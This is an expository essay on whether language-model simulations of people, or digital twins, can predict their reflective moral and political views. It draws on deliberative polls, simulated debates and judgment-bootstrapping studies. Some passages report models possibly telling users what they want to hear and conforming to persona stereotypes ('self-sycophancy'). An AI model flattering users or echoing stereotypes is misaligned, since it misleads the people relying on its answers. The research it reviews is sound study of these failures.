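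People can give fluent reasons for a moral view that they did not express minutes before. This matters for the interviews that researchers use to build digital twins, because those interviews are full of explanations. When a person explains her answer, she may be giving reasons she has acted on for years, or reasons she came up with during the interview.

### Stable errors

A person who gives the same answer every time can still be mistaken about her considered view. Suppose the woman's brother opposes assisted dying because he believes the law would let doctors act without the patient's consent. He will say no today, in two weeks and next year, but he might say yes if someone showed him the text of the law. His retest agreement would be perfect, but it would be no evidence that he had considered the question.

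Retests can also reproduce errors caused by a question's wording, because they normally repeat the question word for word. In a well-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Most people prefer the first programme. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people will die under the first, most prefer the gamble. A person who sees only the first wording may choose the certain programme on every retest, even though her preference depends on the wording, which she would probably not defend as a reason for her choice.

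Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether experts are less easily swayed. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In one, a person saves five people by switching a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one. In the other, the person saves them by pushing or dropping someone into its path. Participants then chose between programmes like those above, described once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of deaths.

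The order of the cases and the wording of the programmes substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and no less than they affected the other academics'. The effects were no smaller among people who knew these problems, called themselves experts on them, or reported having a stable opinion before the experiment. The last group matters most for simulations, because these people would presumably have told an interviewer that their minds were made up, yet the order of two questions still affected their judgments.

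In an earlier study (2012), the same researchers found tentative signs that the order of cases affects the principles people endorse as well as their verdicts. Philosophers who saw the cases in different orders differed in how willing they were to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The pattern varied across principles, but it gives some empirical support to Rawls's worry that the end point of reflection may depend on the order in which a person meets the arguments.

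### What a short reflection does

The researchers in the 2015 study told half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not shrink the order and wording effects. Fifteen seconds is not much time to reflect, although participants could take as long as they liked.

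Other experiments have changed people's answers with modest interventions. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had some participants solve a few arithmetic problems before judging moral dilemmas. The first answer that comes to mind for these problems is wrong, which encourages people to check their intuitions. People who solved them first gave more utilitarian verdicts, meaning they were more willing to accept a harm that prevented a greater one. In a second experiment, participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings and either a strong or a weak argument that it was not wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only for people who had extra time to think.

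Later work has mostly supported the link between reasoning and utilitarian verdicts. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) argue for this link in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. In other experiments, some preregistered, instructing people to rely on reason made them more willing to sacrifice others for the greater number and to sacrifice themselves. People also sometimes revise a verdict when they realise that it conflicts with a principle they accept, which is a small part of the process Rawls described.

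The experiments show only that prompting people to reason can shift their answers toward utilitarian ones, not that utilitarian answers are the considered ones. Someone who at first says a surgeon should not kill one patient to save five may reflect and conclude that she was right, for better reasons than she had before.

They also reveal little about individuals, because comparing groups yields only averages. In an invented example, 40% of people approve of an act when they answer at once, and 50% of a similar group approve after time to think. The extra time must have changed the answers of at least 10% of people, but it could have changed as many as 90%, if everyone who would have approved at once came to disapprove and most of the others came to approve. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction of one person's first answer needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

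### America in One Room

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, gives people much more to reflect on. Between two surveys, a random sample of citizens reads briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another.

In 2019, America in One Room brought together 526 registered voters recruited by the survey organisation NORC from a random sample of addresses. Over a long weekend, they deliberated on immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin and colleagues reported in a 2021 analysis that deliberation can bring the parties' supporters closer together on polarised policy questions.

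Participants also became slightly less hostile towards the other party. On five questions, such as whether "those people" think clearly or know enough, the average answer fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wali and Tayyab, who compare simulated voters with the poll's participants, calculate that it fell by 0.37 among Republicans, 0.26 among independents and only 0.07 among Democrats.

An average fall of about 0.2 is compatible with very different changes among individuals. One person in five might have moved down by a single point while everyone else stayed the same, in which case a carry-forward baseline, which repeats each person's original answer, would be exactly right for 80% of people. Or 52% of people might have become friendlier by five points and 48% more hostile by five, and the baseline would be badly wrong about everyone. Reports of deliberative polls tend to stress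 the average because the polls are meant to find out what a whole public would think if it had the time and the information, but the average is of little use to a proxy for one person.

Some of the individual changes in any deliberative poll also come from inconsistency. In the dilemma study, half of the ratings changed within about a week, although the participants had received no briefing and had not met for discussion. To find out how many people change their answers because of deliberation, researchers need a similar group that answers the questionnaire twice without deliberating.

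### Talking with a language model instead

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether conversations with language models change people's minds in the way that deliberation does. They took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans online, assigned each to one of six models, and measured their views before and after the conversation. A randomly chosen quarter talked to the model about travel instead, as a control.

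Discussions of the proposals lasted about ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Individuals' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the 0-to-10 scale for the questions about American politics and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. Support for a proposal tended to rise or fall after the conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This tendency did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

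The two processes did not have the same effect on disagreement, however.

| Change from before to after | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 (politics), +0.10 (chatbots) |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The rise in spread is uncertain, because the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). It is clearer that deliberation with other people brought the parties together and conversations with a model did not.

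An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Four people rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8. After a group discussion, they rate it at 4, 5, 6 and 7. If they had instead talked separately with a model, they would have rated it at 2, 4, 7 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 either way, but the group discussion halves the standard deviation, while the separate conversations increase it by about a fifth. The first person's rating rises by two points after the group discussion and stays the same after the conversation with the model.

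Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than strangers of a different political persuasion do, but they did not test this. The two settings also differed in other ways. People talked with a model for ten minutes but with strangers for a weekend, and the participants were different people, surveyed several years apart. Whatever the cause, the comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the one answer a person would give on reflection. Both processes supply information and arguments, and both are plausible ways of thinking a question through, but the same person might reach different views depending on which one they went through.

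### Why a post-deliberation answer is only a stand-in

People's answers after a deliberative poll fall short of considered judgments for several reasons, some of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge when they defend such polls as a standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing, and nobody can do so neutrally. The ideal of citizens reasoning together belongs to a Western liberal tradition, and other moral traditions may not share it. All of Hewitt and colleagues' data also come from the United States.

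Time is another limit. America in One Room asked participants about 47 policy proposals, so a weekend left little time for each. Someone might come away well informed about immigration and still answer the energy questions from first impressions. The questions were also mostly about policy. Deliberation may work differently on assisted dying, where new facts can settle less of the disagreement and participants may have watched a parent die. Rawls would exclude judgments people make when they are upset or have a personal stake, and a deliberative poll does not screen for either.

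The final questionnaire, given after deliberation, has the same weaknesses as the first, and a person who filled it in again two weeks later would presumably change some of her answers. Her answers may also depend on who was in her discussion group. If she hears six neighbours agree with one another, she may go along with them, and with six different neighbours she might have answered differently.

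Researchers could partly measure how much people's moral views after deliberation depend on how the deliberation is run. Organisers can randomly assign similar people to groups that receive the briefing in a different order or have different moderators, and survey them again some months later. They need separate groups because a person who has already deliberated about a question can't come to it fresh a second time. If a care home's residents discussed a companion robot in this way and the groups reached very different views, a simulation of what one resident would think after reflection would also have to specify how she had reflected.

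## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

Researchers can take a simulation of a deliberative poll's participants through a similar process and check whether its answers change as the participants' answers did. This is the closest available test of whether a simulation tracks reflective answers, because it compares the simulation with answers that people gave after deliberating. To be useful, the simulation has to predict those answers better than the carry-forward baseline, which assumes that nobody changes their mind.

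### One briefing and five models

Wali and Tayyab built a simulated respondent for each of the 526 participants in America in One Room, the 2019 poll of American voters. The prompt for each one contained 13 facts about the participant, such as party, age, income and marital status. A model used this prompt to answer the poll's questions, then answered them again with a balanced policy briefing before each question. Each answer was a whole number from 0 to 10, and the second prompt did not include the first answer.

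The study used 72 of the poll's 107 questions. Of these, 47 were about policy, five were about the opposing party, and the rest were about facts, values and people's sense of political influence. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72 for all 526 people. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for all 526, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each answered 20 for 100 people.

The main results come from the five questions about the opposing party, such as whether "those people" know enough or think clearly. Wali and Tayyab call a simulation's change a *match* if it goes in the same direction as the human's and is similar in size. A *reversal* goes the opposite way, an *overshoot* goes the right way but much too far, and *rigidity* means almost no change.

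| Who answered | Average change in hostility | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1's simulated Democrats, Republicans and independents all became more hostile after reading the briefing. The model's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions. With so few questions about the other party, this contrast is suggestive at best, and it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. DeepSeek's rigidity also varied by subject. It repeated 97% of its answers about the other party, but only 56% of its answers on policy.

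The size of the overshoot is less certain than the table suggests. Four of the five statements are criticisms, but one is a compliment: "They have good reasons; there just are better ones on the other side." Participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points after deliberation, which was counted as an increase in hostility in the average of −0.21. With the compliment reverse-scored, participants' hostility fell by 0.62 points and Gemini's by 1.31. On that scoring, Gemini overshot by a factor of about two, whereas Wali and Tayyab report a factor of more than six. Claude and Llama probably overshot by a similar factor to Gemini, if their answers to the compliment changed as little as Gemini's did. GPT-5.1's reversal remains, at +0.53.

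### A briefing about pasta

To find out what caused these changes, Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefings with Wikipedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini then both became less hostile, by 0.75 points each. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, since the model moderates as Gemini does when that content is absent. They call the mechanism self-sycophancy, meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing.

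The control supports part of this explanation but casts doubt on the rest. Reading about chess gives people no reason to think better of their political opponents, so a sound procedure should have produced a change near zero. The fall of 0.75 probably comes from the form of the prompt, which opened with the question in the first survey but put a long text before it in the second. If the same effect was present in the main experiment, more than half of Gemini's fall of 1.36 had nothing to do with the arguments.

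Subtracting the effect of the irrelevant text gives a rough estimate of the policy briefing's own effect. For Gemini this is a fall of about 0.6, no larger than the corrected human change. For GPT-5.1 it is a rise of 1.25, which makes the reversal more pronounced. The estimate assumes that the two effects add up, and the human data have no equivalent control. Still, it suggests that the political text did push GPT-5.1 towards hostility, as Wali and Tayyab say, and that much of what they call overshoot is an artefact.

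A second experiment named the party in each statement ("Democrats just don't know enough"). GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile to the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's became less hostile to the other party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab attribute the difference to two stereotypes, hostility to opponents and loyalty to one's own side. The loyalty label fits Gemini poorly if the rise of 0.42 means its partisans agreed more with criticisms of their own party.

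The change of wording alone had a large effect. When the statements were about "those people", the same simulated Democrats and Republicans on Gemini became about 1.5 points less hostile. When the statements named the party, the drop was only 0.34 points, which is closer to the human figure. Reversal and overshoot therefore depend on both the model and the wording, and a model that passes this test with one questionnaire may fail it with another. Attempts to fix these failures also had unpredictable results. Letting simulated participants read one another's comments reduced GPT-5.1's rise from 0.50 to 0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot.

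### Closer to the final answer or further away

When a simulation is used as a proxy for people's reflective answers, its final answers matter more than how much they changed. Wali and Tayyab report the average answer to each of the five statements, so we can calculate how far each set of predictions was from participants' answers after deliberating.

| Prediction of participants' final averages | Average error, in points out of 10 |
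|---|---|
| Participants' own averages before deliberating | 0.62 |
| Gemini before the briefing | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.1 after the briefing | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.1 before the briefing | 1.32 |
| Gemini after the briefing | 1.43 |

Participants' earlier average answers predicted their final ones much more accurately than either model did. After the briefing, GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people but ended slightly closer to their final answers, because its initial answers had been too friendly on several statements. Gemini moved in the same direction as people but ended up further from their final answers. On the statement that the other side believes untrue things, people's average went from 7.67 to 7.37, while Gemini's went from 5.73 to 3.37. These are averages for five statements in one poll, but they show that the direction of change alone is a poor guide to whether a simulation has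 become better at predicting people's considered views.

The carry-forward baseline is much weaker for individuals. Participants' answers about the other party moved by an average of 2.1 points, up or down, and their policy answers by 2.0. Only about a quarter of the answers about the other party and a third of the policy answers stayed exactly the same. The average change in hostility was small because large individual changes mostly cancelled out. Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, and a good simulation of a person's reflection would have to predict the rest.

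There is little sign that GPT-5.1 could predict how an individual would change their mind. Wali and Tayyab looked at cases where both a participant and the matching simulation had changed an answer about the other party. For the average participant, the two moved in opposite directions 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers present this figure as proof that the reversal was not confined to a few personas. It is also the only individual-level result in the study.

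The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some respects. Participants spent a weekend in discussion and questioned experts, while the simulations read a text. Wali and Tayyab also limited each reply to a number alone and switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, so it could not work through the arguments before answering. Newer models have since replaced all five models.

### Debates that end where monologues do

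*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and had them discuss as well as read. It argues that a simulated deliberation can represent a public only if its participants start with that public's opinions and then respond to one another.

The simulated people's opinions differed from real people's before any discussion began. Jang and colleagues gave each of 640 simulated Koreans a demographic profile and a written life story, then asked them eight questions from two national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions. The share of GPT-6-sol's respondents choosing a position differed from the real share by an average of 31 percentage points, and the other five models were off by 23 to 31 points. For instance, nearly all the simulated Koreans preferred flexible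 working hours to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real Koreans. The life stories did not help, since a prompt with only four demographic facts was off by 30 points. A prompt with no personal information was off by 41.

The simulated answers were also far more uniform than people's. On three environmental questions, Jang and colleagues gave the simulated respondents the original questionnaire, which asks for a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The simulations also reproduced differences between groups poorly. In 110 comparisons where the survey found one group more favourable than another, GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51. In an American version of the test, 97% of the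 simulated respondents took the same position on abortion, against 61% in a Pew survey.

Jang and colleagues held debates among six simulated citizens, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the transcript so far and spoke once, and after each round the agents privately chose a position. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, depending on the question, and most groups moved from an even split to a clear majority. Two other language models rated the discussions as respectful and the speakers as more responsive to one another in later rounds. Someone reading the transcripts might conclude that the agents had persuaded each other.

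To check, the researchers ran the same agents in a *sealed monologue*, in which each agent spoke three times but could see only its own earlier statements. The results were nearly the same. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six agents chose the environment after both the debates and the monologues. In five of the six models, the overall difference between debates and monologues was less than half an agent per room. Other agents' arguments had some influence on individual rooms, mostly on the one question that had initially divided the simulated public, but most of the change in the agents' positions also occurred without them.

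One line of the prompt affected whether agents changed sides much more than the discussion did. When the first speaking instruction reminded an agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides fell from about half to nearly zero, and for the other models to between 1% and 27%. Transcripts from rooms where no agent changed sides scored at least as high on nearly every measure of quality as those from rooms where many did. How open-minded a simulated citizen appears therefore depends largely on the prompt. If the woman's delegate attends a simulated debate on assisted dying, it may keep her position because one line states it, or change sides because that line is missing, and neither result would be evidence of how she would respond to the arguments.

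### Drift towards a fixed point

An earlier study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), suggested that the model's default stance changes agents' views when other participants do not. It simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", so that its answers would reveal the default stance. Every agent regularly rated how serious the problem under debate was.

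In simulated debates run by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the default agent hardly moved, and the partisan agents drifted towards its position even when it was absent. Two simulated Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas an experiment with Labour and Conservative supporters in England had found that like-minded groups become more polarised. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on answers it had written in the role of a Republican and reran the debates with the original persona prompts. The agents now drifted towards the new stance. This is good evidence that the underlying model's own stance shifts the opinions of the characters it simulates. But the study used models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5, and its agents were invented characters, so there were no real people whose changes of opinion they should have reproduced.

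The 2026 results support the idea of a fixed point but place it differently. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, rooms simulated by GPT-6-sol ended close together on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimous on one side, evenly split, or unanimous on the other. Sometimes the majority ended up with a view that nobody in the room had held at the start. On five of the seven questions, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of these end points.

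On some questions, the agents ended their debates at the opposite extreme from the answer GPT-6-sol gives without a persona, which suggests they were not drifting towards the model's default stance. Without a persona, the model put switching to clean energy ahead of adapting to floods and heat waves 99% of the time. After debating, almost every simulated Korean chose adaptation, as 97% of them had in the survey. The same happened on a question about which climate technology to support. The agents seem to drift towards the model's picture of what such citizens think, which can differ from both the model's own default and the citizens' real opinions.

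This is worse for a personal delegate than a drift towards the default would be, because it is harder to detect. A researcher can find a model's default by asking it a question without a persona. The answer the model predicts for a typical 58-year-old Catholic bookkeeper depends on the persona prompt, and it may look like the real person's own conclusion.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a final three-day session. They released individual records from the first survey, from which the panel was drawn.

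For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from those records, matching the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona prompt contained the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered once, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

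| Who answered | Before information | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

The panel ended with a clear majority for resuming, while all six models ended with a majority for halting, though GPT-4.1-mini's was narrow. Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, but the panel's support rose slightly. The sealed monologues ended within nine points of the debates. A prediction that the panel would keep its initial view would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the closest simulated debate missed by 10.

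When the researchers asked directly and without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The panel's steady 57% to 59% support for resuming counts only people who had decided, so it does not show that about a third of the panel made up their minds during deliberation. The undecided share fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. Across the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 40%. The newly decided split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. Carrying forward their first answers cannot predict their final positions, because they started with no position. When Jang and colleagues allowed their agents to be undecided, the share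 undecided before the debate ranged from 11% to 67%, depending on the model.

In another condition, the researchers told each agent which side the real respondent had initially chosen. Every model's final share moved closer to the panel's, landing between 43% and 54%, mainly because the agents adopted the side they were given. In every model, at least 88% of the agents whose own answer after reading had differed from the respondent's ended up on the respondent's side. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from repeating the respondent's initial answer, as the carry-forward baseline does.

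The researchers also presented the same opposing argument with different labels. Between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own previous statement, and between 10% and 57% when it came from another participant. Real people might also discount a stranger's opinion, and the experiment had no human comparison. But a person who found an argument against her view under her own name would have some chance of noticing. (The Swedish survey in which people defended reversed answers is a reminder not to be too confident about that.)

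This test is also limited because the two summaries were only about 340 Korean characters each, and the agents had no moderator and no experts to question. Each simulated citizen was based on only five demographic facts, which is very little. Even an exact match in the percentages would not have shown whether a simulated farmer who switched sides corresponds to a real farmer who did, and nobody can check this because the organisers released individual records only for the first survey.

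### Individuals before and after a discussion

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing individual change, using a dataset collected for that purpose. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, several of them moral, such as whether euthanasia, abortion or suicide can be justified. Participants first rated their private opinion on a six-point scale and explained it in writing. They then chatted for four minutes with each of the other three people in their group, posting a short public statement before each chat, and gave their private opinion again afterwards.

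Each participant's digital twin received the person's demographics, first opinion, written explanation and first public statement. It then went through the discussion with the other twins in its group. Chuang and colleagues scored how well a twin's change matched its person's change:

$$E_{\text{update}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|(\hat y_i^{\,\text{after}}-\hat y_i^{\,\text{before}})-(y_i^{\,\text{after}}-y_i^{\,\text{before}})\Big|$$

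where *y* is the person's private opinion and *ŷ* is the twin's. Suppose the woman moves from 5 to 4 after talking to her group, and her twin moves from 5 to 2. The error is 2. Since the twin starts from the person's own first opinion, the carry-forward baseline would have an error of 1, the distance that she actually moved. A twin is useful only if its error, averaged over many people, is smaller than the average distance that people move.

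The twins converged more than the people they simulated. During the discussion, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among twins running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. People with extreme opinions mostly kept them, while the twins moved towards the middle. One participant still distrusted mainstream news organisations in the last round, but that person's twin had "a change of heart" and finished at the other end of the scale.

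Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on what participants in other groups had written. This lowered the error in predicting individual changes, and it also worked for two other small models and for topics absent from the training data. The participant's twin now continued to express distrust of the news. The standard deviation now fell by only 0.06, slightly less than among people. Excessive agreement is therefore not inevitable, but it is unclear how the model improved. It may have learned which arguments move which people, or mainly that people seldom move far in half an hour, in which case it would do little more than the carry-forward baseline.

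Chuang and colleagues found that untrained twins moved towards a conversation partner's opinion more consistently than people did, whereas Jang and colleagues found that the other participants hardly mattered in the Korean debates. These results seem to conflict but may be compatible. A twin that starts at one end of the scale will usually have a partner whose opinion is closer to the middle. If the model moves every twin towards the middle regardless of what it hears, the twin will appear to be moving towards its partner. Running the same twins in a sealed monologue would test whether the partner causes the movement.

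These twins had more relevant information than any of the other simulated participants because they had each person's own opinion and reasons on the question under discussion. They still had far less data than the twins that most accurately predict people's present opinions, which are built from two-hour interviews or hundreds of survey answers. No published study appears to have put twins of that kind through a deliberation alongside the people they represent. Richer data might help because an interview, unlike a list of demographic facts, can include an account of a time when the person changed her mind, such as how her father's illness affected her view of assisted dying.

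## Whether matching present answers is evidence about reflective ones

No one has yet put richly informed simulations through a deliberation, so anyone who wants to use one as a proxy for a person's considered judgments has to argue from its accuracy on present answers. The argument is that the simulation tends to agree with what the person says now, and what she says now tends to agree with what she would say on reflection, so the simulation must also tend to agree with her reflective answers. This conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

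### How far two correlations constrain a third

Let *a* be the correlation across people between simulated and stated answers, and *b* the correlation between stated and reflective answers. The correlation between simulated and reflective answers can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and present answers for their richest prompted simulations on survey questions with ordered options, so we can use that for *a*. Nobody has measured *b*, the correlation between present and reflective answers, for moral questions, so suppose it is 0.8. Then *ab* is 0.51 and √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) is 0.46, so the correlation between simulated and reflective answers lies between 0.05 and 0.97.

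Each set of answers can be pictured as an arrow, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.64 is an angle of about 50 degrees, and one of 0.8 is about 37 degrees. The simulation's arrow and the reflective arrow are therefore about 13 degrees apart if they are on the same side of the stated one, and about 87 degrees apart, which is almost no correlation, if they are on opposite sides.

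The middle value, 0.51, holds if the simulation's errors are unrelated to the changes people would make on reflection. Near the top of the range, the simulation differs from people's present answers just where their reflective answers would, so it predicts their reflective views better than their present answers do. Near the bottom, it reproduces the part of their present answers that they would drop after thinking. With *a* at 0.64, the simulation is guaranteed to correlate positively with people's reflective views only if *b* is above 0.77.

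On political questions, there is some reason to fear a value below the middle. Simulated attitudes follow ideology more closely than real ones do, and deliberative polls have tended to bring the parties' supporters closer together. A simulation that relies on party loyalty would then match present answers partly because of something that deliberation weakens. On questions where people respond to irrelevant wording and the simulation does not, its error about their present answers could instead bring it closer to their reflective ones.

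### A hundred answers before and after reflection

Suppose a group of people give 100 yes-or-no answers, 20 of which change on reflection, and a simulation matches 73 of the stated answers. Park and colleagues reached about that rate with interviews and survey histories, though many of their questions had more than two options.

If a simulation contradicts a person's stated answer to a yes-or-no question and she changes her mind on reflection, the simulation matches her reflective answer. The number of reflective answers it matches therefore depends on how many of the 20 changes fall among the 27 disagreements. If *x* of them do, the simulation matches 53 + 2*x* reflective answers.

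| Changes that fall among the 27 disagreements | Reflective answers the simulation matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53 |
| 5.4 (the average if errors and changes are unrelated) | 64 |
| 10 | 73 |
| 14 | 81 |
| 20 | 93 |

The carry-forward baseline, which predicts that each person will keep their present answer, matches 80 of the 100 reflective answers. The simulation makes the same prediction as the baseline for 73 people, so the comparison depends on the other 27. To beat the baseline, the simulation must match the reflective answers of more than half of those 27, which requires at least 14 of the 20 people who change their answers to be among them.

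A simulation that falls short of this could still help researchers identify answers that are more likely to change. In the third row, people change 10 of the 27 answers that differed from the simulation's (37%) but only 10 of the 73 that matched (14%). Replacing the woman's answer with the simulation's would be a mistake, because she is still more likely to keep hers than change it. But a disagreement would be a good reason to ask her to think about that question again.

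The carry-forward baseline also works only when the person has already given an answer. If the woman's care home proposes a companion robot and nobody has asked her about it, a simulation only has to beat weaker guesses. In Park and colleagues' data, the sample's most common answer matched about 59 of every 100 stated answers. If 20 of those 100 answers change on reflection for unrelated reasons, the most common answer would match about 55 reflective answers, and the simulation would match 64. That lead would probably shrink on a question as unfamiliar as the robot, since digital twins have done much worse on new questions than on standard survey items. The most common answer among people who had already deliberated about such robots might also be a better guess than either the simulation or the sample's most common answer.

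If the woman is able and willing to answer, asking her takes a few minutes. Simulations are therefore most useful when she can no longer answer, or when there are far more questions than she could answer. For instance, a simulation could be used to choose which ten of 200 proposals to put to her.

### When a model outperforms the person it copies

The case for the inference assumes that a person's quick and reflective answers both express her values, and that the reflective ones express them better. A simulation that has learned those values from hundreds of her answers might then come closer to her reflective view than one of her hurried replies does.

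Goldberg (1970) found something similar in *Man Versus Model of Man*, using data on 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each psychologist saw only a patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Without using the correct diagnoses, Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, a weighted sum of the scores that reproduced the ratings as closely as possible. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas' had 0.31. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. Formulas fitted to ratings of a seventh of the patients were still more accurate than the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons on the rest.

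The explanation is that people apply their own rules unevenly because they get tired, bored or distracted, and a formula does not. Goldberg expressed this with an equation from earlier work on judgment:

$$r_{\text{judge}}=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2},\qquad r_{\text{model}}=G\,R_e$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well the best possible formula predicts the diagnosis from the scores, and *G* measures how closely the judge's weighting agrees with that formula. *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how consistently the judge follows the weighting, and *C* measures any skill that a weighted sum misses. For the average psychologist, *R<sub>e</sub>* was 0.46, *G* was 0.68, *R<sub>s</sub>* was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The judge's weighting, if applied consistently, would therefore have an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge's inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and the extra skill adds about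 0.05.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from weather forecasts to loan decisions, and found that models of judges correlated with the outcome about 0.07 more strongly than the judges did. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. An earlier meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment*, also found that the models did better on average in every category of task, and that their advantage was larger over less expert judges. Since most people are novices at the ethics of assisted dying, the larger advantage over novices might seem encouraging.

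However, the improvement need not come from capturing the judge's own policy. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random except for their direction. On Goldberg's task, these formulas scored 0.30 on average, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and a formula with equal weights scored 0.34. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five studies Dawes reviewed. Most of the benefit came from weighting relevant information in the right direction and adding it up consistently.

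With a personality questionnaire, a researcher knows in advance which scores point towards psychosis. On a moral question, people often disagree about which way a consideration counts. The woman's faith might count against assisted dying, or it might count in favour through the idea of mercy she takes from it. Nobody can decide whether to weight her faith for or against without already knowing what she would conclude.

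### Without an answer to check against

Goldberg could show that the formulas were better only because he had the hospitals' diagnoses. He proposed the method for situations without such a criterion, and thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. The assumption is plausible for a suicide-prevention worker who never learns what happened to most callers, because each caller either attempted suicide or didn't, even if no one recorded it. It is less clear that there is already a fact about what the woman would think after reflection, particularly if that depends on how she reflects.

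The studies closest to the moral case are those in which the criterion was itself a person's judgment, such as one physician's rating of the severity of a patient's heart failure. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four such tasks. The models' advantage on them was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so these studies provide almost no evidence about whether the effect holds for tasks of this kind.

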